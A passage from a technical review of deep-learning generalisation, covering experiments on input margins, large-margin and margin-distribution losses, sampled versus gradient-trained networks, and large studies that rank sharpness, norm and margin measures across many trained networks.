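The next experiment compares two networks on the same correctly labelled images. This avoids the objection that no network can generalise from random labels, however wide its margins are.

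### Twin networks

Farhang and colleagues trained a pair of two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images, with the same target margin. One network also had to fit 1,000 randomly labelled images with that margin. Both networks had normalised margins of about 0.63 on the 500 shared images, but test accuracy was 81% for the network trained only on correct labels and 35% for the other.

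A bound of the usual kind holds for all weight settings at once, so it applies to both twins, whatever extra images one of them was trained on. If it depended only on the Frobenius-normalised margins of the 500 images, it would have to be at least 65% to cover the bad twin's error, and it could be no lower for the good twin, whose error is 19%.

Farhang and colleagues also made a second kind of pair, finding each network's weights in a different way. They drew random weights for a seven-layer network until it correctly classified five images of the digits 0 and 1, then trained another network with gradient steps to give the same outputs on those images. The margins of the two networks differed by less than 0.004%. The researchers made 1,000 such pairs at each of eight widths, and at some widths the two kinds of network clearly differed in average test accuracy. Since the margins and weight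 norms matched, something else about gradient training must have caused the difference.

Nearly all of these experiments used fully connected networks and at most 1,500 MNIST images. The exception is a version of the last experiment that used small convolutional networks to distinguish dogs from ships in CIFAR-10. In that version, the sampled and trained networks in each pair also differed in test accuracy.

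### When test accuracy follows the margin

The margin did affect test accuracy when the labels were correct and nothing else interfered. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and changed the normalised margin in three ways: varying the size of the initial weights with a fixed target margin, varying the target margin without constraining the weights, and varying the target margin with the full recipe. Each time, networks with larger normalised margins were more accurate on test images. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided. This is good evidence for a causal effect, because three different interventions gave nearly the same relationship.

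To explain it, they turn to Gaussian processes. If the layers are extremely wide and the weights are random, a network's outputs on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose the network has $L$ layers, $\sigma$ is the scale of the weights in each, and the labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$. Among all the random networks that fit the training images with output margin $\gamma$, the output on a new image is normally distributed with

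$$\text{mean}=\gamma\,C_1,\qquad\text{variance}=\sigma^{2L}\,C_2 .$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the new image and the training images, and $C_1$ also on the training labels, but neither depends on $\gamma$ or $\sigma$. The probability that such a network classifies the new image correctly is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma^L}\cdot\frac{y\,C_1}{\sqrt{C_2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio $\gamma/\sigma^L$ plays the part of the normalised margin. For an image with $yC_1/\sqrt{C_2}=1$, the probability is 54% at a normalised margin of 0.1, 84% at 1 and 99.9% at 3. A small margin leaves the random part of the function large compared with the part that the labels determine.

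The formula also implies that averaging should have the same effect as widening the margin. The average output of $m$ networks has the same mean and $1/m$ of the variance, so the average of 100 networks with a normalised margin of 0.1 should be right 84% of the time on this image, like one network with a margin of 1. Farhang and colleagues tested this with five-layer networks that classified MNIST digits as even or odd. Averages of many small-margin networks were as accurate as single large-margin ones, and samples from the Gaussian process gave very similar curves.

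The same formula is consistent with the failures. If $yC_1$ is negative, a larger margin makes the wrong answer more certain. If the training labels are random, $C_1$ is useless on new images, so the network does not generalise at any margin. However, the model describes randomly sampled networks of infinite width, and the paired sampled and trained networks show that gradient training can find a different solution even when the margins match.

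### Large-margin losses in convolutional networks

For convolutional networks, most of the evidence comes from new training losses. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, built a loss from the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and a wrong class $j$, the penalty is

$$\max\left\{0,\;\gamma+\frac{f_j(x)-f_y(x)}{\|\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_y(x)\|}\right\},$$

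where $f_j$ and $f_y$ are the logits and $\gamma$ is now the distance that the loss asks for. The fraction is the estimated distance with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is 100, a correctly classified image at a distance of 70 costs 30, and a misclassified image 5 units on the wrong side costs 105. The loss adds up such penalties for the input and several inner layers, together with a small amount of cross-entropy.

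Computing the exact gradient of this loss requires second derivatives. To save memory, Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant in each update, which made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. Training still took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

The loss did widen the margins. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the average estimated distance from test images to the decision boundary was about 100, compared with about 70 with cross-entropy. The table gives test accuracies in per cent. The attack in the last row shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the loss.

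| Test | Cross-entropy | Large-margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full training set | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, full training set | about 90 | about 90 |
| ImageNet, full training set | 78 | 78 |
| MNIST, 80% of training labels wrong | 93.9 | 96.4 |
| ImageNet, images altered to fool the network | 33 | 44 |

Training for a larger margin did not improve test accuracy on full training sets with correct labels. It helped when the training data were scarce or mislabelled, or when the test images were adversarially perturbed. The best margin network beat cross-entropy by about 3.7 percentage points with only 68 MNIST training images, and by 2.5 points with 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10. The Gaussian-process account suggests that, because cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits apart, the randomness that a wider margin removes may already be negligible when clean data are plentiful. These experiments did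 not test that explanation directly.

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training set. It made the MNIST networks more robust to such images, but Elsayed and colleagues saw no benefit from it with small training sets or noisy labels. This is further evidence that robustness to small changes and accuracy on ordinary new images can improve separately.

The loss also does not normalise the distances at the inner layers, so a network can enlarge them just by rescaling its layers. This may be why the loss predicts generalisation poorly. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues used it to predict the generalisation gap in their three collections of networks and obtained adjusted $R^2$ values of 0.35, 0.68 and 0.74, compared with 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 for their normalised margin statistics.

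### Making margins more even

A different kind of loss aims at the whole distribution of margins. Lyu, Wang and Zhou (2018), in *Improving Generalization of Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Margin Distribution*, prove a bound on test error that contains the factor

$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda},\qquad\lambda=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the output margins}}{\text{mean of the output margins}} .$$

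Doubling all the logits leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. Their loss has a target margin $r$ and a tolerance $\theta$. It is zero for margins between $r-\theta$ and $r+\theta$ and applies a squared penalty outside that band, so it penalises margins that are too wide as well as too narrow.

They compared it with cross-entropy on AlexNet and CIFAR-10. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | Regularisation | Cross-entropy | Margin-distribution loss |
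|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| All | dropout | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| All | batch normalisation | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| All | both | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| 5% | none | 36.3 | 47.1 |
| 5% | dropout | 50.7 | 58.7 |

These gains are larger than any that Elsayed and colleagues found on a full training set, but they are smallest in networks that already use dropout. Lyu and colleagues deliberately left out weight decay, VGG and ResNet, so the loss might add little to a stronger training setup. On MNIST, the loss raised accuracy from 99.09% to 99.16%.

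The bound explains only a small part of this. On one set of CIFAR-10 networks, $\lambda$ on the training images was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.31 with the new loss, which lowers the factor in the bound from 2.4 to 1.9. The penalty on very wide margins also keeps the network from becoming extremely confident, which might help for reasons unrelated to the bound. Either way, the experiment is better evidence for making margins even than for making them wide.

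### Randomly sampled and trained networks

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, extended the comparison of sampled and trained networks to a small convolutional network (LeNet), a fully connected network and a small ResNet. They tested the volume hypothesis, which holds that most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, so SGD itself contributes little to generalisation. The compute needed for sampling grows exponentially with the number of training images, so they used at most 32 images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 at a time.

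The experiments measured a geometric margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest other logit, divided by the steepest slope of that difference at any training or test image. The divisor is the same for every image, unlike in an estimate that uses the slope at each image.

Chiang and colleagues had found that sampled and trained networks were about equally accurate. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the initial weights, which Chiang and colleagues drew uniformly between −1 and 1. Such large weights produce large logits, so the loss is nearly zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then vanish and SGD stops with narrow margins. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, average test accuracy was 82.8% for sampling, 83.6% for SGD with these initial weights and 96.3% for SGD with standard ones. Running SGD from sampled networks that already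 fitted all 16 images raised average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%.

They then varied the size of the networks, with these results:

| Change | Trained with SGD | Randomly sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | wider margins, higher accuracy | slightly wider margins, accuracy mostly unchanged |
| More layers | narrower margins, accuracy lower or unchanged | narrower margins, lower accuracy |

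Margins and accuracy mostly moved together, which fits the margin account. In a separate experiment, Mouton found that the average input margin and test accuracy both rose with network capacity on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But changing the width or depth also changes which functions a network can represent, so neither experiment shows that the margin caused the change in accuracy. In the easy task of telling 0 from 7, SGD kept its accuracy in deeper networks even as the geometric margin shrank.

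The choice of normalisation can reverse a conclusion. Chiang and colleagues normalised by the product of Frobenius norms and found that, among sampled networks with similar normalised losses, the wider ones were more accurate. Peleg and Hein made the same kind of comparison using the geometric margin and found the opposite. The product of Frobenius norms overstates a network's steepness by an amount that depends on its width, so it is unreliable for comparing networks of different widths.

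Depth also seems to be harmful only in some settings. In Jiang and colleagues' collection of networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, deeper networks nearly always had the smaller generalisation gap, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful with enough data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that for matrix factorisation, a simple model of a deep network, sampled solutions generalise better as depth increases and worse as width increases.

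Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling shrinks as the training set grows. They studied small convolutional networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, using a random walk that avoids accuracies it has already visited often, rather than guessing weights until a network fits. For their basic network on MNIST, a typical perfect fit to the training data had a test accuracy of 28.5% with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7% and 88.5%, so its lead fell from about 30 points to 13.5. The results varied between architectures, and the study did not measure margins. The results do suggest that a difference between sampled and trained versions of a network on five images is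 weak evidence about training on 50,000.

### What a wider margin can cause

Rescaling a network's weights can change sharpness without changing the network's function, but widening input margins always changes the function because it moves the decision boundary. Every method of widening margins therefore also changes the network's predictions on other inputs, and test accuracy depends on those predictions.

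The margins of the training images constrain the function only at and around those images. Farhang and colleagues' two networks agree there but differ everywhere else, and their accuracies are 81% and 35%, so a wide margin is not enough to make a network generalise. In the same study's ordinary setting, widening the margin did improve accuracy, most plausibly by suppressing random variation in the function between the training images. That benefit requires correct labels and margins that are initially small. On full image datasets, wider margins made Elsayed and colleagues' convolutional networks more robust but no more accurate, as one would expect if ordinary training had already provided most of the benefit.

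## Comparing measures across many networks, architectures and training recipes

The experiments described so far mostly compare a few networks or a few training methods. A measure that explains generalisation should also rank networks correctly when they differ in many ways. Since 2019, researchers have tested this on collections of hundreds or thousands of networks. Each later study made the test harder in some way, and the measures that did best in the first study now look less reliable.

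### Changing one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues (2019) compared 2,187 network configurations, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, weight decay, optimiser, width and depth (2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers). They trained the whole set five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

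They trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. If they had stopped after a fixed number of epochs, networks that learn faster would have ended with a lower loss, and the loss alone would have predicted the generalisation gap. They left out data augmentation because augmented networks generalise better but fit the training images less closely, so any measure that reflects the training loss would seem to predict generalisation. They also folded batch normalisation into the filters before computing the measures, because the scale of a normalised filter is otherwise arbitrary.

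Kendall's tau over all the networks can be misleading, because a measure can score well just by tracking one influential setting. The following imaginary networks show how.

| Network | Depth | Batch size | Measure | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 | 9 | 12% |
| B | 2 | 64 | 7 | 14% |
| C | 2 | 128 | 8 | 16% |
| D | 8 | 32 | 3 | 5% |
| E | 8 | 64 | 2 | 6% |
| F | 8 | 128 | 1 | 8% |

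The measure correctly ranks all nine pairs of networks with different depths, but only one of the six pairs with the same depth, B and C. Ten pairs agree and five disagree, so tau is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33.

Granulated rank correlation, which Jiang and colleagues introduced, computes tau separately within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting. If only the batch size varies, tau is −0.33 for networks A to C and −1 for D to F, an average of −0.67. If only the depth varies, there are three groups of two networks, and tau is 1 in each. The granulated score is the average over the two settings, (1 − 0.67)/2, or 0.17. In general,

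$$\psi_i=\frac1{m_i}\sum_{\text{groups}}\tau(\text{group}),\qquad \Psi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\psi_i ,$$

where $m_i$ is the number of groups that differ only in setting $i$, and $n$ is the number of settings. In the real study, each setting had 729 groups of three networks.

Jiang and colleagues calculated the scores of a hypothetical measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random. Its tau over all their networks would be a respectable-looking 0.362, but its $\Psi$ would be only 0.11. They also used a test based on mutual information, and this test became the scoring rule of the 2020 competition.

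### Sharpness ahead of margins in 2019

Jiang and colleagues measured sharpness by finding the largest perturbation at which the training error stayed at 10% or less and taking its inverse, rather than by fixing a radius and recording the rise in loss. A sharp minimum tolerates only small perturbations, so it gets a high value. The "relative" versions scale the perturbations to the weights, much as adaptive sharpness does. For the output margin of a network, they used the tenth percentile of the margins over its training images, a more robust substitute for the smallest margin.

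The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. The last column averages the individual scores for the five settings that leave the architecture unchanged. The noisy oracle, included for comparison, ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Measure | Tau, all networks | $\Psi$ | $\psi$ for depth | Average without depth and width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
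| Worst-case sharpness, relative | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.50 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.36 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.896 | 0.22 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.200 | 0.43 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 | −0.01 |
| Spectral margin bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.38 |
| Product of Frobenius norms over margin | −0.295 | 0.130 | −0.907 | 0.38 |
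| The same, with a root that depends on depth | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.882 | 0.37 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.21 |
| Noisy oracle | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.47 |

Relative worst-case sharpness did best. Its correlation with the gap was positive for all seven settings, though only 0.148 for dropout. Its $\Psi$ was higher than the noisy oracle's, and was 0.517 on SVHN. But over all pairs of networks, the oracle did much better. Two networks that differ in several settings usually have gaps that are further apart, which makes them easier to rank, but sharpness did not benefit from this.

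Output margins barely predicted the generalisation gap among networks of the same architecture. This is partly because the study trained every network to the same cross-entropy loss. An image's loss depends mainly on its output margin, so the margins had little room to differ. The measure also scored −0.593 for dropout. More dropout usually reduced the gap, but networks with more dropout tended to have smaller output margins.

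Dividing by norms of the weights did not solve the problem. The spectral margin bound ranked networks in the wrong order for all seven settings. Jiang and colleagues point out that dropout may itself increase the norms, although it usually improves generalisation. The two Frobenius rows of the table differ only in how they treat depth. The second takes the $L$-th root of the squared product for a network with $L$ layers and multiplies the result by $L$. This hardly matters for networks of equal depth, but it changes the score for depth from −0.907 to 0.882 and the overall tau from −0.295 to 0.391. Whether normalised margins seem to predict generalisation across depths therefore depends mostly on the normalisation, and the theoretical bounds contain the product without the root.

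The size of the gradient noise at the end of training also did well, with $\Psi$ at 0.292 and positive scores for all seven settings. Jiang and colleagues regard it as a measure of a kind of flatness.

### From average to worst case

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging on the grounds that a theory is only as good as its worst prediction within the range of cases it is supposed to cover. If a measure predicts the effect of a change correctly in nine situations and always gets the tenth wrong, its average score corresponds to a $\Psi$ of 0.8, which does not reveal that it fails completely in one situation.

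Their test looks at pairs of settings that differ in one respect, for example depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal. They call such a pair an environment. For each environment they trained ten networks with each of the two settings, using different random seeds, and compared all 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error of a measure $C$ is the share of pairs in which it ranks the generalisation gaps $G$ in the wrong order:

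$$\mathrm{SE}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[1-\mathrm{sgn}(G'-G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C'-C)\big].$$

A coin flip would score 0.5. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error in any environment.

They trained 10,000 convolutional networks without shortcut connections, varying the learning rate, depth, width, number of training images (6,250 to 50,000) and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). To avoid penalising measures for noise, they ignored pairs of networks whose generalisation gaps were too similar to rank reliably with 10,000 test images. By their formula, the gaps must differ by about 2 percentage points for a pair to count. They also dropped environments with too few usable pairs, which left 328 of the 4,000 environments in which only the width changed.

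All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1. For each of them there was at least one environment in which it was wrong for every pair of seeds. The results for the individual settings were more varied:

- Most measures correctly predicted that more training data reduces the gap. Some products of Frobenius norms grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks, the same problem that Nagarajan and Kolter had found in fully connected ones.
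- For changes of depth, many measures failed in most environments. The relative version of average-case sharpness was among the better ones. It did well when the depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five, and nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- On SVHN alone, the path norm predicted the effect of depth correctly in every environment.
- For changes of width, every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1.
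- Norm-based measures did best for changes of learning rate.

Judging a measure by the worst of several thousand environments is a very demanding standard, and Dziugaite and colleagues also use the failures to find out where a measure works. When they pooled environments that shared the same change, such as every move from depth 2 to depth 3, the largest sign-errors of relative average-case sharpness and of the path norm divided by the margin fell well below 1. Both measures therefore predict the usual effect of a change better than its effect in each particular case.

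The study also did not test worst-case sharpness, the best-performing measure in the earlier study, although its 24 measures include several versions of average-case sharpness. It shows, however, that the earlier scores depended on the collection of networks. Jiang and colleagues had found several measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, but in the new collection no measure did much better than chance on average. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that differences in the settings are one reason, since most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not.

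They do not require a measure to cause generalisation, and they explain why with a support vector machine, which finds the separating line with the widest margin. A bound based on the length of its weight vector can predict its test error well. But lengthening the vector after training changes the bound without changing any predictions, so the length cannot be a cause. A theory that relies on the length may still be useful if its users know in which cases the relationship holds.

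### Comparing networks on one loss surface

Sharpness has a good defence against some of these failures. Changing a network's depth or width changes its set of weights, and changing the training set changes the loss, so either change produces a different loss surface. The idea of a flat minimum does not imply that minima on different surfaces can be compared. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore compare only networks with the same architecture and training images, and always measure sharpness on the same images without augmentation.

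The defence accounts for most of the failures in the 2020 study, because four of the five settings change the loss surface and only the learning rate does not. It also rules out some of the evidence for sharpness, such as the score of 0.824 for depth, though the average of 0.50 over the other settings remains. If sharpness is meaningful only on one loss surface, it cannot explain why larger networks or networks trained on more images often generalise better.

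Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two hypotheses under this restriction. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalise well, although some sharp ones may too.

They trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others, instead of sliding filters over the image. Some training recipes used strong data augmentation and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and others used neither. Within each recipe, they varied the learning rate and the radius of SAM. They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1%, so that the gradient would not dominate the measurement. They then compared 12 definitions of sharpness at several radii.

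Among the ResNets, adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error within each training recipe, but the correlation largely disappeared across recipes. Over all the ResNets, the rank correlation was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. Sharpness could therefore be used to rank two networks trained with mixup, but not to rank a network trained with mixup against one trained without it. Practitioners often have to make the second kind of comparison, and it satisfies the rule about a single loss surface.

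The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even within a recipe. Without logit normalisation, the correlation was −0.68. Networks with the same test error could differ in sharpness by a factor of ten. The flattest networks were not consistently the best in either architecture, so the weak hypothesis failed too.

The learning rate probably explains much of the correlation within recipes, because higher rates gave flatter networks in both architectures and often improve the accuracy of ResNets trained from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay also control the amount of noise in SGD. Many earlier studies varied exactly these settings. Their many networks may therefore be closer to a single piece of evidence that more noise leads to both flatter minima and better accuracy.

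### Larger and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied existing models closer to those people use in practice, all of them transformers. They mainly measured worst-case adaptive sharpness in a box, with groups of 256 images.

| Models | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar methods, learning rate of a final training phase | close to zero or negative |
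| 72 versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | learning rate, epochs, weight decay, augmentation, label smoothing | no useful prediction |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on a language task | random seed only | at most 0.04 |

The test errors of the ImageNet transformers ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so a good measure had large differences to detect. With logit normalisation, sharpness separated models trained with dropout and stochastic depth from those trained without them, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. Without logit normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

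CLIP is a model trained on a very large set of captioned images, and fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuned CLIP models with flatter minima did consistently worse on altered versions of ImageNet, such as sketches of the same objects. Unlike in ordinary training, a high learning rate is harmful here. It produces flatter minima, but it also changes more of what the model had already learned, which makes the model less robust to unusual images.

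Fifty versions of BERT, a language model, did about equally well on ordinary test examples when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a harder set designed to expose shortcuts, their error rates in one category ranged from 45% to 95%, but sharpness did not predict which versions would fail.

These models are only indirect evidence about convolutional networks. Many also had training errors well above zero, so they were not at minima in the sense the theory requires. The 200 ResNet-18s avoid both problems and give the clearest reason to doubt that sharpness can rank convolutional networks trained in different ways.

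### Measures that change when the network hardly does

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked how much a measure changes when test error stays about the same. Small changes in training usually have little effect on test error, so they expect a measure that captures the reasons for generalisation to be similarly stable.

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with between 100 and 50,000 training images. Test error fell similarly with each of three training methods, but the path norm did not.

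| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts at about 100,000 and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | close to 0.1, and changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 and falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

Dividing the path norm by the output margin gave curves with the same problem. On 10,000 images with an increasing share of wrong labels, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate was also enough to reverse whether the path norm rose or fell. With SGD, increasing the share of wrong labels lowered the path norm at a learning rate of 0.001 and raised it at 0.1, so whether the path norm appears to detect harder data depends on the learning rate.

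The measures also kept changing after training accuracy reached 100%. At a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm continued to rise in the network trained with Adam but slowly fell in the one trained with SGD. Zhang and Louis think Adam keeps enlarging the logits. They compare the reversals to linear regression, where a norm of the solution can keep growing with the amount of data or level off, depending on which kind of solution the training method tends to find.

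One of the more stable measures had a different weakness. It comes from a PAC-Bayes bound and combines average-case sharpness with the size of the weights:

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\sigma^2}+\log\frac n\delta+10\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $\sigma$ is the largest noise level at which the training error stays within 10%. For a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, the measure was nearly the same, although CIFAR-10 is much harder and its test error falls more slowly as data are added. In the label-noise experiment, switching from Adam to SGD at the same learning rate raised it from between 3.6 and 4.7 to between 12 and 13. Corrupting the labels had a much smaller effect.

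Zhang and Louis measured this instability by training three architectures on two datasets with 7 learning rates, 2 optimisers, 2 stopping rules and 8 random seeds. For pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most 1 percentage point, they computed the median difference in the logarithm of each measure. The table converts some of their results into the factor by which each measure typically differs between two similarly accurate networks.

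| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse output margin | 1.23 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative | 1.27 |
| Average-case sharpness | 1.52 |
| PAC-Bayes measure above | 1.68 |
| Path norm over margin | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | about $10^{28}$ |

Zhang and Louis note that low instability does not make a measure good, and the number of weights is an example. The score also depends on how the measure is written. The square root of the path norm ranks every network in the same order as the path norm but has a typical factor of only 1.7. Similarly, the enormous figure for spectral norms reflects a product over many layers. The reversed trends therefore count more heavily against a measure than these factors do, because no rescaling could remove them.

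Another objection is that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because different optimisers can find different functions. Zhang and Louis agree, and say they object only when a measure changes while test error and predictions stay essentially the same. But two networks with equal test error can still compute different functions, with different margins, and Zhang and Louis's experiments with different optimisers do not rule this out. A clean test needs two training runs that produce exactly the same function.

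### A learning-rate schedule that inflates the weights

Zhang and Louis found such a pair by extending a 2019 result by Li and Arora. It applies to scale-invariant networks, whose output does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive number. A network has this property if normalisation follows every trainable layer and the last layer stays fixed. Because $L(c\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every $c>0$, differentiating both sides gives

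$$\nabla L(c\theta)=\frac1c\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Weights that are ten times as large have a gradient one tenth as large.

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Let $\alpha=1-\eta\lambda$, and consider the enlarged weights $\tilde\theta_t=\theta_t/\alpha^t$. Dividing the update by $\alpha^{t+1}$ and replacing the gradient at $\theta_t$ by $\alpha^{-t}$ times the gradient at $\tilde\theta_t$ gives

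$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=\tilde\theta_t-\eta\,\alpha^{-(2t+1)}\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta_t).$$

If rescaling a network's weights leaves its function unchanged, gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$ and a fixed learning rate $\eta$ is equivalent to a second run without weight decay whose learning rate grows exponentially. At every step the second run's weights are a multiple of the first's, so both runs compute the same function. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, after 100,000 steps the second run has weights about 150 times as large and a learning rate about 22,000 times as large. Zhang and Louis prove the equivalence for SGD with momentum, where the second run can keep some weight decay that decreases over time.

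One test used a fully connected, scale-invariant network trained on MNIST. With faster-growing learning rates, test error barely changed, but the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude. The PAC-Bayes measures probably rise because the fixed last layer limits how much noise the whole network can tolerate, even though the normalised layers tolerate more as their weights grow.

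This is the argument of Dinh and colleagues, but with an unusual but valid training schedule instead of a change made by hand after training. The same remedies apply, and adaptive sharpness would not change. Measures computed after folding batch normalisation into the filters, as in the 2019 and 2020 studies, would not change either, because the larger scale of a filter cancels against the larger scale of its outputs. The result therefore rules out using raw weight sizes in normalised networks, but not sharpness or margins in general.

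For comparison, Zhang and Louis computed a bound that does not use the trained weights. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training set, which they approximated with a Gaussian process. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and followed the decline in test error with more data. But it gives the same value to every network with the same architecture and training images, so it cannot predict which of them generalises better.

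### Corrupted images and choosing a network

All these comparisons of convolutional networks used clean test images or treated altered ones as a secondary question. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether a measure that works on clean images also works when the test images are degraded. They used CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of slightly changing images. Both keep the same classes as CIFAR-10. They trained a small three-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer ResNet and Network in Network on clean images for 100 epochs. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed, as well as the depth and width of Network in Network.

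Judged by granulated correlation, many sharpness measures predicted the generalisation gap on both clean and degraded images, making sharpness the most consistent family. Norm and margin measures gave mixed results. Some measures that were weak on clean images were more useful on degraded ones, including measures of how well a network's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The improvement in these confidence measures came mostly from one architecture, Network in Network, with a score of 0.355 on CIFAR-10-C against 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two architectures.

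They also computed sign-errors as in the 2020 study. For Network in Network on CIFAR-10-C, many measures were no better than chance at predicting the effect of a change in learning rate, but a broad range did well for weight decay. This partly agrees with Andriushchenko and colleagues, because a measure that mostly reflects one training setting will look good or bad depending on which setting an experiment varies.

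Their last test is the most practical. From each of 26 sets of trained networks, a measure had to pick one, using no degraded images. The score is the normalised regret:

$$\frac{\text{gap of the chosen network}-\text{smallest gap in the set}}{\text{largest gap in the set}-\text{smallest gap in the set}} .$$

If the gaps in a set range from 20% to 40% and the measure picks a network with a gap of 23%, the regret is 0.15. The table gives averages over the 26 sets, with 95% intervals.

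| Way of choosing | Average regret | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to weight size, with the initial weights as reference | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Size of the loss gradient with respect to the image | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

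Sharpness and the image gradient, which is closely related to the input margin, both did much better than chance. But they did only slightly better than ordinary held-out accuracy, and the intervals overlap. Nakai and colleagues note that the target is the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on degraded images, so the network with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate. They reduced this problem by including only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, but they had not fixed that threshold in advance, and some of their comparisons changed without it.

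These rankings may not carry over from one collection of networks to another. A measure with almost the same name as the winning one had the lowest $\Psi$ in Jiang and colleagues' main table, at −0.541. If the two are computed alike, the measure that was best for choosing among networks in one collection ranked them backwards in another. One response is to stop relying on a single quantity, as Cheng and colleagues' 2026 study does by pairing sharpness with a measure of complexity.

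## How sharpness and margins are related

Sharpness describes how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, and an input margin is how far an image can change before it crosses the decision boundary. The two are linked because changing the weights also moves the boundary. If the boundary passes close to a training image, a small change to the weights can put the image on the wrong side, so narrow margins should go with sharp minima.

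### Why a narrow margin makes a minimum sharp

For a linear classifier the link is exact. Suppose an input $x$ lies at a distance $d=|w\cdot x|/\|w\|$ from the boundary. The smallest change $\delta$ to the weights that moves the boundary onto $x$ has length $|w\cdot x|/\|x\|$, so

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|w\|}=\frac{d}{\|x\|}.$$

If the weight vector has length 1 and the input has length 10, the weights must change by at least 20% to flip the classification of an example at distance 2 from the decision boundary, but by only 1% for an example at distance 0.1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight changes $w\cdot x$ by an amount with standard deviation 1, which flips the first example 2.3% of the time and the second 46% of the time.

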